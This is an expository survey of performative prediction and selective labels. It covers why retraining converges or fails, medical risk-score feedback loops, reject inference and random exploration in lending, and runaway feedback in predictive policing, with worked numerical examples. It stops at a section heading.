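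- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive, meaning that if two models are a distance $\delta$ apart, their data are at most $\varepsilon\delta$ apart. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the cases in one set to turn it into the other.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it at a linear rate, which means that the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round:

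$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

If two models are a distance $\delta$ apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon\delta$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon\delta$. Each slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of $\theta$, so the two minima are at most $\beta\varepsilon\delta/\gamma$ apart. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\rho = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If one of them is stable, retraining leaves it unchanged, and the other moves towards it when $\rho < 1$.

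For the bus company, $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the distance to the stable frequency halves each time, from 2/3 to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/12. If mean demand were $1 - \theta$ instead, $\rho$ would be 1 and the frequency would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss of $\theta z$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and $z = \varepsilon\theta$. This loss is a straight line in $\theta$, so its minimum is at one end of the range, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses in machine learning, also fail the strong-convexity condition unless the operator adds a penalty on large parameters.

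Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that the rate in the theorem is the best possible for an operator who refits only to the latest data, and showed that averaging the data from the last two deployments can do better. In a related setting, where sensitivity depends on the models' predictions instead of their parameters, averaging raised the limit on the equivalent of $\rho$ from 1 to about 1.155. Averaging more than two deployments has not given a better guarantee so far. If the bus company with mean demand $1 - \theta$ averages its last two measurements, its first six frequencies are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.5625, and later ones then settle at 1/2.

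### Why stability is no sign of quality

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound can be reassuring when the effects are weak. But the bus company's frequencies can only range from 0 to 1, and the bound is also 1, so it doesn't narrow down how far apart the two models could be.

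*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can even be the worst one available. Its example fits the bus company if frequent service attracts passengers, so that mean demand per bus is $0.75\theta$. The performative risk is then $\theta^2/2 - 0.75\theta^2 = -0.25\theta^2$, and a full service ($\theta = 1$) earns 0.25. But the company measures demand of 0.75 per bus and cuts the frequency to 0.75. Demand falls, so it cuts again to 0.5625, and its profit drops from 0.25 to 0.141 and then 0.079. Because $\rho$ is 0.75, the theorem guarantees that this downward spiral converges to the only stable model, which is to run no buses.

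Miller and colleagues found that, under an extra condition on the distribution map, every local minimum of the performative risk is also a global minimum if $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, which is half the limit for retraining. Between the two limits, retraining is certain to converge, but it may do so to the model with the highest performative risk.

An optimal model isn't necessarily good for the people it describes either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk: learning, or predicting current behaviour better, and steering, or changing behaviour so that it is easier to predict. An example by Perdomo and colleagues, applied here to a school, shows the difference. Half of the pupils would otherwise have a 70% chance of passing an exam and the other half 30%, but a prediction above 50% encourages a pupil and one below 50% discourages them, moving the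 true chance up or down by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 76.7% and 23.3%, and both figures are correct. The optimal model predicts 90% and 10%, which makes the true chances 80% and 20%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because it has made the results more predictable, partly by discouraging the weaker pupils.

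### Decisions with a cutoff

Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, and schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A tiny change in the model can then move people across the cutoff and change their outcomes a lot. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin public schools, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. With such a jump, no finite $\varepsilon$ can bound how much outcomes change relative to the change in the model.

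Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 with squared loss. The outcome is 0 if $\theta$ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Suppose $\theta$ is the predicted risk of illness for a group of patients, and doctors treat them all if it is at least 1/2. Without treatment they all fall ill, and with it none do. If the model predicts 1, doctors treat everyone and nobody falls ill, so the refitted model predicts 0. Doctors then treat nobody and everyone falls ill, so the next refitted model predicts 1. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

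When a model strongly affects its data, a stable model can be hard to find even without a jump. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in January 2026 that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when $\rho$ is clearly above 1. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Let $R_T$ be a learning algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds, defined here as its total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data. They prove that an equal mixture of the $T$ models the algorithm deployed is stable to within an average error of $R_T/T$ for any distribution map.

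The proof relies on the fact that many online learning algorithms keep their regret low even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next case. A population that reacts to the model can't be worse than such an opponent. The only remaining error is the difference between the cases the operator drew and the averages they came from, which cancels out over time.

For strongly convex losses, one such algorithm refits the model to all data collected so far, not just the latest. In the example with patients, starting from a prediction of 1, the next predictions are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and they approach 1/2. But the treatment keeps changing, because doctors treat everyone when the prediction is exactly 1/2 and nobody in the next round, when it is slightly lower. The guarantee covers prediction error, not how many people fall ill.

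These methods can need very many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses and a model with $d$ parameters, they show how to find a mixture that is stable to within an error $\eta$ in about $d\log(1/\eta)$ deployments. With ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants, compared with about a million under the earlier guarantee for gradient descent. They also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. If the conditions of the original theorem hold with $\rho$ at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture gives a single stable model.

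### Aiming for the optimum

An operator can check whether a model is stable using only the data from its deployment. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder because the operator has to compare it with every other model, evaluating each on the data it would produce if deployed (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Methods that aim for the optimum therefore have to try other models, make assumptions about how people respond, or both.

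**Estimating the distribution map.** If the bus company runs the service at frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8, it measures mean demand of 0.9 and 0.6. The straight line through these points is $1 - 0.5\theta$, from which the company can calculate the best frequency, 1/2. Miller and colleagues apply the same idea to models with $d$ parameters. They deploy randomly chosen models, use regression to estimate how the data shift with each parameter, and minimise the estimated performative risk. Their method needs about $d/\Delta$ samples to get within $\Delta$ of the lowest risk, compared with about $d^2/\Delta^2$ for methods that only try small changes and observe the loss. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their details to look creditworthy, a few thousand samples were enough, while a method that only tried small changes had not fully converged after a million.

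However, each sample in the regression requires deploying a new random model, which a hospital or bank would be unlikely to accept. The method also assumes that the data shift in proportion to the parameters. If that assumption is wrong, some error remains no matter how much data the operator collects. When data are scarce, though, a method whose assumption is roughly correct can still outperform methods that assume less.

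**Performative gradients.** *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the slope of the performative risk into the ordinary slope, with the data held fixed, and a second part that comes from the change in the data. For the bus company in the first example, these are $\theta - (1 - 0.5\theta)$ and $0.5\theta$. At the stable frequency of 2/3, the ordinary slope is zero, so retraining no longer changes the frequency. But the second part is 1/3, so the company should run fewer buses.

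Izzo and colleagues estimate the second part from changes in the data between recent deployments. They must know the general form of the distribution, such as a normal distribution with a shifting mean, and have at least as many recent deployments as the model has parameters. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), they extended the method to populations that take time to adapt. Both versions use gradient descent, so they can end up in a local minimum if the performative risk has several.

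**Bandit methods** search the whole range of models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses all the data from each deployment. After deploying $\theta_t$, the operator can calculate the average loss any other model $\theta'$ would have had on the same cases. The performative risk of $\theta'$ differs from that figure by at most $L_z\varepsilon\|\theta' - \theta_t\|$, so the operator can rule out some bad models without deploying them. The operator needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ to do this, and the search can still be very slow. With ten parameters and performative effects that aren't negligible, the guaranteed limit on the average loss from searching falls like $T^{-1/12}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

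An operator may also be able to learn about performative effects from old records if it kept both the predictions and the outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss modelling the outcome with the prediction as an additional input. This can work if the system randomised its predictions or gave only a few distinct scores. If each prediction was a smooth, fixed function of a person's details, the operator may be unable to tell from the records whether the outcome came from the details or from the prediction. This is a form of the overlap problem.

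### Medical risk scores

Hospitals want the warnings from risk scores to lead to treatment that prevents the predicted events. This becomes a problem when a hospital trains its next model on the resulting records.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients are at high risk. Without treatment, half of them deteriorate, compared with 10% of the other patients. The score identifies the high-risk patients correctly, doctors treat them all, and the treatment prevents four-fifths of the expected cases. In the hospital's records, 10% of the patients in each group deteriorated, so a model fitted to these records predicts the same risk for both groups. If the hospital deploys this model and doctors follow it, they stop treating the high-risk patients, and 100 of them deteriorate instead of 20.

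Adding the older records restores the difference, but it doesn't protect patients permanently. If doctors treat at a predicted risk of 25% and the hospital always refits to its full history, the estimate for the high-risk group settles around 25%. The average can stay there only if three in eight groups of high-risk patients go untreated.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated loops of this kind for models that predict death and acute kidney injury. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retraining. In another scenario, the hospital used a kidney model and then built a mortality model from the resulting records.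 That mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, so deploying one model can damage another that is never retrained.

Errors can also grow in the opposite direction. If doctors record a diagnosis partly because the model suggested it, a false alarm enters the training data as a real case. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, warns that retraining loops can amplify errors and increase false positives, to a degree that depends on the choice of model complexity and cutoff. In *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues examined how such loops degrade models. Their 2022 follow-up studied error amplification when hospitals update deployed models.

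Routine monitoring can start the loop. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation that changed patients' recorded outcomes as if doctors had acted on a published model's warnings. The more often doctors intervened and the better the treatment worked, the lower the model's measured AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. The model was as good as before. A hospital that thought the model had got worse might retrain or abandon it, even though the score fell because acting on its warnings prevented bad outcomes.

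To correct for this, a hospital needs to know which patients the model affected. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* draws the same lesson from the study by Vaid and colleagues. If the hospital knows that it treated all the high-risk patients and that the treatment prevents 80% of cases, it can divide the observed 10% by 0.2 to recover the true risk of 50%. If it wrongly believes that the treatment prevents only 60%, it gets 25%. Fitting the model only to untreated patients avoids having to assume how well the treatment works, but the high-risk group has none, and it would be hard to justify creating some by withholding an effective treatment at random.

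Retraining can still be useful when the world changes for reasons other than the model's predictions. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, refitting a model every six months raised its average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 on emergency records from 2018 to 2023. The simulation replayed historical records, so it can't show what would have happened if the model's predictions had influenced who was admitted.

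The evidence that retraining harms medical models comes mostly from simulations. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) said that feedback loops amplifying bias had not yet been observed in healthcare, and that most work assumed models would not keep learning after deployment. Farina and Perdomo cite later studies with real data from medicine, education and online search in which predictions changed outcomes. To show that retraining on such outcomes harms a model, a hospital would have to retrain a model on outcomes it had altered and then measure how well the new version worked. None of the medical studies described here did that.

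## Lending decisions and outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

A lender's data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for the cases a decision-maker accepted, tested or inspected. A hospital that retrains a risk score, by contrast, learns what happened to every patient. Lakkaraju and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017 with the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend only if a judge releases them.

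A lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to the American online lender LendingClub from 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected the other 86% of applications. The loan amounts for the two groups are also recorded differently. For a rejected applicant, the file shows the amount requested, while for a borrower it may show a smaller amount set by the credit department.

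### How a group drops out of the data

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) defines a type of applicant as censored if every version of the model rejects them for as long as the system is in use. The rejections may be correct, but the lender can't tell because it sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts.

In one simulation, 15% of applicants belonged to a group whose members often repaid, but the only members in the lender's first records had defaulted. A model fitted to these records predicted that members would default, so the lender rejected the whole group. No new members entered the data, and each refit relied on the same few defaulters. The lender approved none of the group over 12 rounds, compared with 58.6% when it started with representative records.

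The lender can't see the mistake in its own figures. The model had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.795 on the loans the lender made, but 0.671 on all applicants. The model that started from representative records scored 0.779 on loans made and 0.777 on all applicants, so a lender that compared the two models on its own loans would have picked the worse one.

Suppose 70 of 100 applicants of some type would repay, but the lender's early records wrongly list 40% of repaid loans as unpaid. Only 42 applicants then appear to repay, so a lender with a 50% cutoff rejects all 100. A temporary change to the lender's model can have the same result as biased early records. In another simulation, the lender adjusted only its first model, as it might during a recession, and every later model kept rejecting the group.

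A refusal prevents the lender from learning whether the applicant would have repaid. It can also have a performative effect by hurting the applicant's next application, since people who can't borrow can't build a credit history. Chien and colleagues put the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million.

### When everyone would repay

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. Each applicant has one feature $x$, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter $\theta$, between 0 and an upper limit $B$. It predicts that an applicant will repay with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

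If the lender saw every outcome, its average log loss would be

$$0.9\ln(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\ln(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

The slope of this expression is $\sigma(\theta) - 0.1$, which is positive for every allowed $\theta$, so the best value of $\theta$ is 0. The model then predicts 50% for everyone, and the lender accepts everyone.

Now suppose the lender starts with $\theta = 0.1$. The model predicts 47.5% for the 90%, so the lender rejects them. Everyone it accepts has $x = 1$ and repays. The loss on these cases is $\ln(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ rises, so the next refit sets $\theta$ to $B$. If $B$ is 5, the model predicts 99.3% for the people the lender accepts and 0.7% for the people it rejects. The model's average loss is 0.007 on accepted cases and 4.5 on all applicants, compared with 0.69 at $\theta = 0$.

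Nobody's behaviour has changed, so the convergence theorem for retraining applies in its easiest form, and full data would bring the lender to $\theta = 0$ in one round. Retraining only on accepted cases moves it as far from $\theta = 0$ as the range allows. The lender's decisions stay the same, because it was already rejecting the 90%, but it grows more confident in them. The model is crude, since it can't raise its prediction for one type of applicant without lowering it for the other. A more flexible model could represent a world in which everyone repays, but the lender still couldn't learn from the accepted cases that everyone does.

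### Reject inference

Banks don't know how rejected applicants would have repaid, and have long tried to make up for this with reject inference. Kiefer and Larson (2004), in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*, define it as using the characteristics of rejected applicants to build a credit score.

How well a lender can estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid depends on why it rejected them. If it used only details in its records, accepted applicants repay as often as rejected applicants with the same details would have. If staff overruled the score because of something unrecorded, such as a court judgment for debt, accepted applicants are safer than rejected applicants with the same records.

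Most studies have tested reject inference only on accepted applicants, which doesn't show how well it works on those a lender would normally reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo chose in the normal way. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on data from Monedo's normal lending and tested them on the random loans. The table gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the best-scoring 20–40% of applicants.

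| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | Bad loans | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Leaves them out | 23.9% | 0.798 |
| Label all as bad | Assumes that all would default | 31.4% | 0.668 |
| Hard cutoff | Labels them good or bad by their current score | 24.6% | 0.803 |
| Parcelling | Assigns labels at random, at an assumed default rate for each score band | 24.0% | 0.804 |
| Heckman model | Models acceptance and repayment jointly, to allow for unrecorded causes of both | 23.8% | 0.803 |
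| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% | 0.804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only a selected few | 22.1% | 0.817 |

The established methods made almost no difference, and assuming that all rejected applicants would default did a lot of harm. The last method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, first drops the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, because any label for them would be guesswork, and those who look most like accepted ones, because they add little. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a stronger model trains on the enlarged data. Dropping applicants accounted for the largest part of the gain, and attempts to remove the bias completely made the predictions worse.

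The improvement of 1.8 percentage points is modest. With so few test loans, each rate in the table is uncertain by one or two points, although the differences between methods are more precise because the methods were tested on the same loans.

Kozodoi and colleagues found more to gain from correcting how a lender evaluates its models. Evaluating a model on accepted loans alone typically gave an AUC that was off by 0.12. They reduced the error to 0.01 by drawing outcomes for rejected applicants at random, using the default probabilities from an existing score, and averaging the results over many draws. In a simulated lender that retrained 500 times, the bad rate estimated from accepted loans was 1.4%, while the true rate was 21%. The random draws removed about half of this error. The existing score is itself biased, but using its rough estimates for rejected applicants was still better than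 leaving them out.

### Weighting and doubly robust estimates

Reweighting in credit scoring is a version of inverse-propensity weighting. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) states its main assumption, which is that the chance of default does not depend on whether the lender accepted the applicant. Reweighting also requires overlap, which is missing when a lender uses a fixed cutoff.

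A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a prediction. Let $\mu(x)$ be the repayment probability that a model fitted to accepted applicants gives to someone with details $x$, let $\pi(x)$ be the chance of acceptance, and let $o$ be 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for the rest. The method replaces each outcome $y$ by

$$\mu(x) + \frac{o}{\pi(x)}\,\bigl(y - \mu(x)\bigr).$$

For an accepted applicant, the second term corrects the prediction by the error that the lender observed. With overlap, the estimated average is correct if either $\mu$ or $\pi$ is correct. Without overlap, a rejected applicant gets the prediction $\mu(x)$, and the lender has no observed errors from similar applicants to correct it. On Monedo's data, an adapted doubly robust method misestimated the share of bad loans by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an estimate that ignored rejected applicants.

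### Comparing loan officers

Because people disagree, their decisions provide information that a single cutoff doesn't. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) builds on work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, who compared strict and lenient judges. The method requires that cases reach decision-makers more or less at random, so that each sees a similar mix.

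Suppose two loan officers each see 100 applicants with the same details on file, and the same share of each group would repay a loan. The strict officer approves 40, of whom 36 repay. The lenient officer approves 70, of whom 57 repay. If none of the 30 applicants the lenient officer rejected would have repaid, the share is 57%. If all of them would have, it is 87%. The same calculation for the strict officer gives a range of 36% to 96%. The share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 57% and 87%.

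An exact figure requires a stronger assumption. The lenient officer approved 30 more people and got 21 more repayments, a rate of 70%. If those 30 people are representative of all applicants, then 70% of all applicants would repay. This would be true if the lenient officer gave each applicant an extra 30% chance of approval. In practice, the extra approvals probably go to middling applicants, because both officers approve the strongest and reject the weakest. Chen and colleagues derive the general condition and call it too strong for many real cases.

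Both versions were tested on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, some of which were hidden according to the decisions of ten simulated officers. Training on the ranges worked better than training on the exact figures, even when the stronger assumption held. This is probably because calculating the exact figures requires dividing one noisy estimate by another. The advantage over ordinary training grew as unrecorded information influenced the officers' decisions more. Propensity weighting did about as well as no correction.

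*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to real decisions at a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when judged by long-run profit, but the short-run measure the lender used to assess them showed no such bias. A fully automated lender can't run this comparison, because every applicant faces the same rule.

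### Worst-case bounds

Valdrighi and colleagues put a range on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against the worst case within it. They get the range by assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the true repayment probability, and suppose it changes by at most $L_x$ for each unit of distance between two applicants' details. If the lender has accepted someone with details $x'$, then a rejected applicant with details $x$ must satisfy

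$$\alpha(x') - L_x\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x') + L_x\|x - x'\|.$$

With $L_x = 0.15$ and an accepted applicant two units away who had a 60% chance of repaying, the range is 30% to 90%. Comparisons with other accepted applicants, including those from earlier rounds, can narrow it.

The expected loss on a rejected applicant is linear in the repayment probability, so the worst case is always at one end of the probability's range. Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the larger of the two endpoint losses. For accepted applicants, they use the real outcomes.

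The paper doesn't prove that retraining in this way converges, but it does bound how far the model can end up from the stable model that full data would have produced. Let $\kappa$ be the most the missing outcomes can move the model in one round. If retraining on full data multiplies distances between models by at most $\rho < 1$ each round, the model ends up within $\kappa/(1-\rho)$ of that stable model. The bound is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people or has narrower ranges for their possible outcomes.

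### Six methods over 400 rounds

Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds, and repeated the simulation ten times. They based the credit scores and repayment rates on American data. In each round the lender fitted a logistic regression and accepted everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. The model also affected applicants' scores, which rose for people with a better than even chance of repaying and fell for the others. The change was larger for people with higher predictions. A penalty discouraged the model from giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

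| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Sees how they would have repaid | The benchmark |
| Accepted only | Leaves them out | Further from the benchmark than the bounded method |
| Reuse of old data | Leaves them out, but trains on the last three rounds | Almost the same as accepted only |
| Self-labelling | Fills in the model's own predictions and refits repeatedly | Further away, but matched the benchmark's loss when the model had stronger effects on scores |
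| Doubly robust | Uses the formula above | Diverged, with very high loss |
| Bounded | Trains against the worst case | Closest to the benchmark, with about the same loss |

Old data didn't help because earlier models had rejected much the same people. Khorsandi and colleagues showed that averaging recent rounds can speed up retraining when the lender sees every outcome. But averaging can't supply outcomes that no round recorded. For the doubly robust method, Valdrighi and colleagues replaced the true chance of acceptance, which a hard cutoff makes either 0 or 1, with the predicted repayment probability. They suggest that the lack of overlap explains the divergence.

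The bounded method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the correct value of $L_x$. By the end, its ranges for rejected applicants ran from about 16% to 24% on average. A real lender can't work out $L_x$ from accepted cases alone, because two populations can repay identically above the cutoff and differently below it, and the lender's records would look the same.

The results weren't very sensitive to $L_x$. When the lender set it 50% too high, the distance from the benchmark rose from 0.212 to 0.282. Setting it 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.159, although the ranges might then miss the truth for some applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues also had the lender estimate a safe upper value by accepting 2,000 applicants at random, which gave 0.287, almost twice the true 0.15. With that value, the distance rose to 0.363, still less than for the competing methods, but the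 loss increased by only 0.001. A lender probably cares more about the loss, and on that measure the self-labelling method sometimes did just as well without any ranges.

### Accepting some applicants at random

Kilbertus and colleagues showed in 2020 that a lender with a fixed cutoff may never be able to learn the best rule from its data, while one that gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance can. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, points out that their objective omits the money a lender loses while learning, and studies a simple case that includes those losses.

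Suppose a lender earns 0.2 on each repaid loan and loses 0.8 on each default, so it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It thinks a new group is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90% or 60%. The average is 75%, which gives each loan an expected loss of 0.05. A lender that considers only the next loan would therefore refuse to lend to the group. Making 20 loans would lose about 1 on average and would usually show which rate is right. If the rate is 90%, every later loan earns 0.1 on average. For a lender that values each loan at 99% of the one before, the chance of those profits is worth about 4 today, which is more than the expected loss on the first 20 loans.

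Wei proves that the best policy for a lender who discounts the future is more lenient at first, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and can stop lending to the group for good. The lender may therefore reject a group that would have been profitable because of a run of bad luck. A lender that cares only about its average profit over an endless future should always keep some chance of accepting applicants from the group, much as a seller judged by regret should never completely stop testing prices.

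Approving a few rejected applicants at random can take a long time to help a small group. Chien and colleagues consider a lender that approves 1% of rejected applicants at random, and a group that makes up 1% of those rejected. If the lender rejects 100 people a round, it will take about 100 rounds to approve one member of the group. In their 12-round simulation, random approval raised the censored group's approval rate from 0% to 14.6% and the true AUC from 0.671 to 0.738.

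Recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to get a loan next time, raised the group's approval rate to 41.6%, or 53% when combined with random approval. These figures assume that every rejected applicant follows the advice, and that doing so makes them more likely to repay. When the advice concerned details that had no effect on repayment, applicants improved their scores but barely improved their chances of repaying.

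### What random loans cost

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate profits by assuming an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. The same terms give a rough estimate of what Monedo's random loans cost. If the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes, it earns $65 on a good loan and loses $155 on a bad one. At a bad rate of 66%, it loses about $80 on the average random loan and about $158,000 on all 1,967.

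The best method in the comparison lowered the bad rate by 1.8 percentage points. Each bad loan avoided is worth $220, so the lender gains about $3.90 on each later loan and would need about 40,000 of them to recover the cost of the random loans. If the lender lost only 30% of what defaulters owed, the random loans would cost about $44,000, and it would need fewer than 19,000 later loans to recover that.

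This comparison attributes the whole improvement to the random loans, although Kozodoi and colleagues used them only for testing. That seems reasonable, because without them a lender could not have reliably told the best method from the ones that did nothing or made things worse. But the loan terms come from American statistics, not from Monedo's accounts, so the result is only a rough estimate.

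Random lending costs less when it is limited to applicants near the cutoff. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that charged 200% a year on four-month loans. Loan officers sorted the applicants they had rejected into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal ones for the officers to approve. The resulting loans appear to have made a profit, though much less than ordinary loans. The lender's managers were apparently right to suspect that their branches had been too strict.

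The officers approved only 53% of the applicants the computer chose, because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. A lender that wants to explore may therefore have to change how it rewards its staff. It should also record the approval probabilities it used, because propensity weighting requires them. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender in Manila that approved marginal applicants with probabilities set in advance.

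### Who pays for exploration

A borrower who defaults can damage their credit record and find it harder to borrow again, whereas a customer in a shop's price test usually risks no more than a bad deal. About 1,300 of the people who received Monedo's random loans fell at least three months behind on repayments, although Monedo would have accepted some of them anyway. Chien and colleagues add that an offer may mislead applicants, who can take it as a sign that the lender expects them to be able to repay.

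But refusing a loan can also harm the applicant. Six to twelve months after the South African experiment, applicants whom the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry than the others. The selected applicants also reported more stress and depression. Their credit scores were no worse after one to two years. The applicants were close to the cutoff, so the results provide little evidence about people whom a lender considers very likely to default.

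Whom a lender accepts at random also determines who bears the risk. One scheme that Chien and colleagues tested favours applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repaying, since ordinary retraining is least likely to reach them. In the simulation with the censored group, this scheme raised that group's approval rate to 21.3%, more than uniform random approval did. But if the predictions are right, the scheme lends to the people most likely to be hurt by a loan. Randomly accepting only applicants near the cutoff avoids this, but misses any group that a faulty model has scored far below it.

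Consent is also a problem. The South African lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part in its decision. Where the law entitles rejected applicants to an explanation, a lender would have to tell some of them that someone with identical details got a loan by chance. The lender could take on more of the cost itself by making its exploratory loans small or charging less interest on them, but it would then learn how people repay those loans, and they may repay its usual ones differently.

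## Policing, hiring and tax audits

A police force can't count the crimes its officers missed on streets they didn't patrol. The number of crimes they discover depends on both how much crime there is and how hard they look for it. If one district has twice as many recorded drug offences as another, it may have twice as much drug crime or twice as many patrols. Employers choosing whom to interview and tax authorities choosing whom to audit have a similar problem, which is a version of the selective labels problem in lending.

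### Patrols that follow past discoveries

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each crime discovered so far, coloured by district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

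Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn and discovery rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the next discovery comes from A with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

The urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the first three discoveries all happen to come from A:

| Balls for A and B | Share of patrols sent to A | Chance that the next discovery is in A |
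|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 47.6% |
| 2 and 1 | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 73.2% |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 78.4% |

The force now sends 80% of its patrols to the district with slightly less crime. This isn't rare, since the first three discoveries all come from A in 22% of cases and all from B in 28%.

If the two crime rates are equal, each district's share of patrols settles at a random level. With one ball of each colour at the start, every level from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In the example, that is district B, which has only 52.4% of the crime.

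However, this can take an extremely long time. The number of balls for A grows roughly as the number for B to the power 10/11, so the ratio of A's patrols to B's halves only when B's discoveries have increased about 2,000-fold. In practice, the split stays close to whatever early luck produced. It shifts faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 days, the busier district came to receive all the patrols, although it had only 56.7% of the crime.

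### Correcting for where the patrols went

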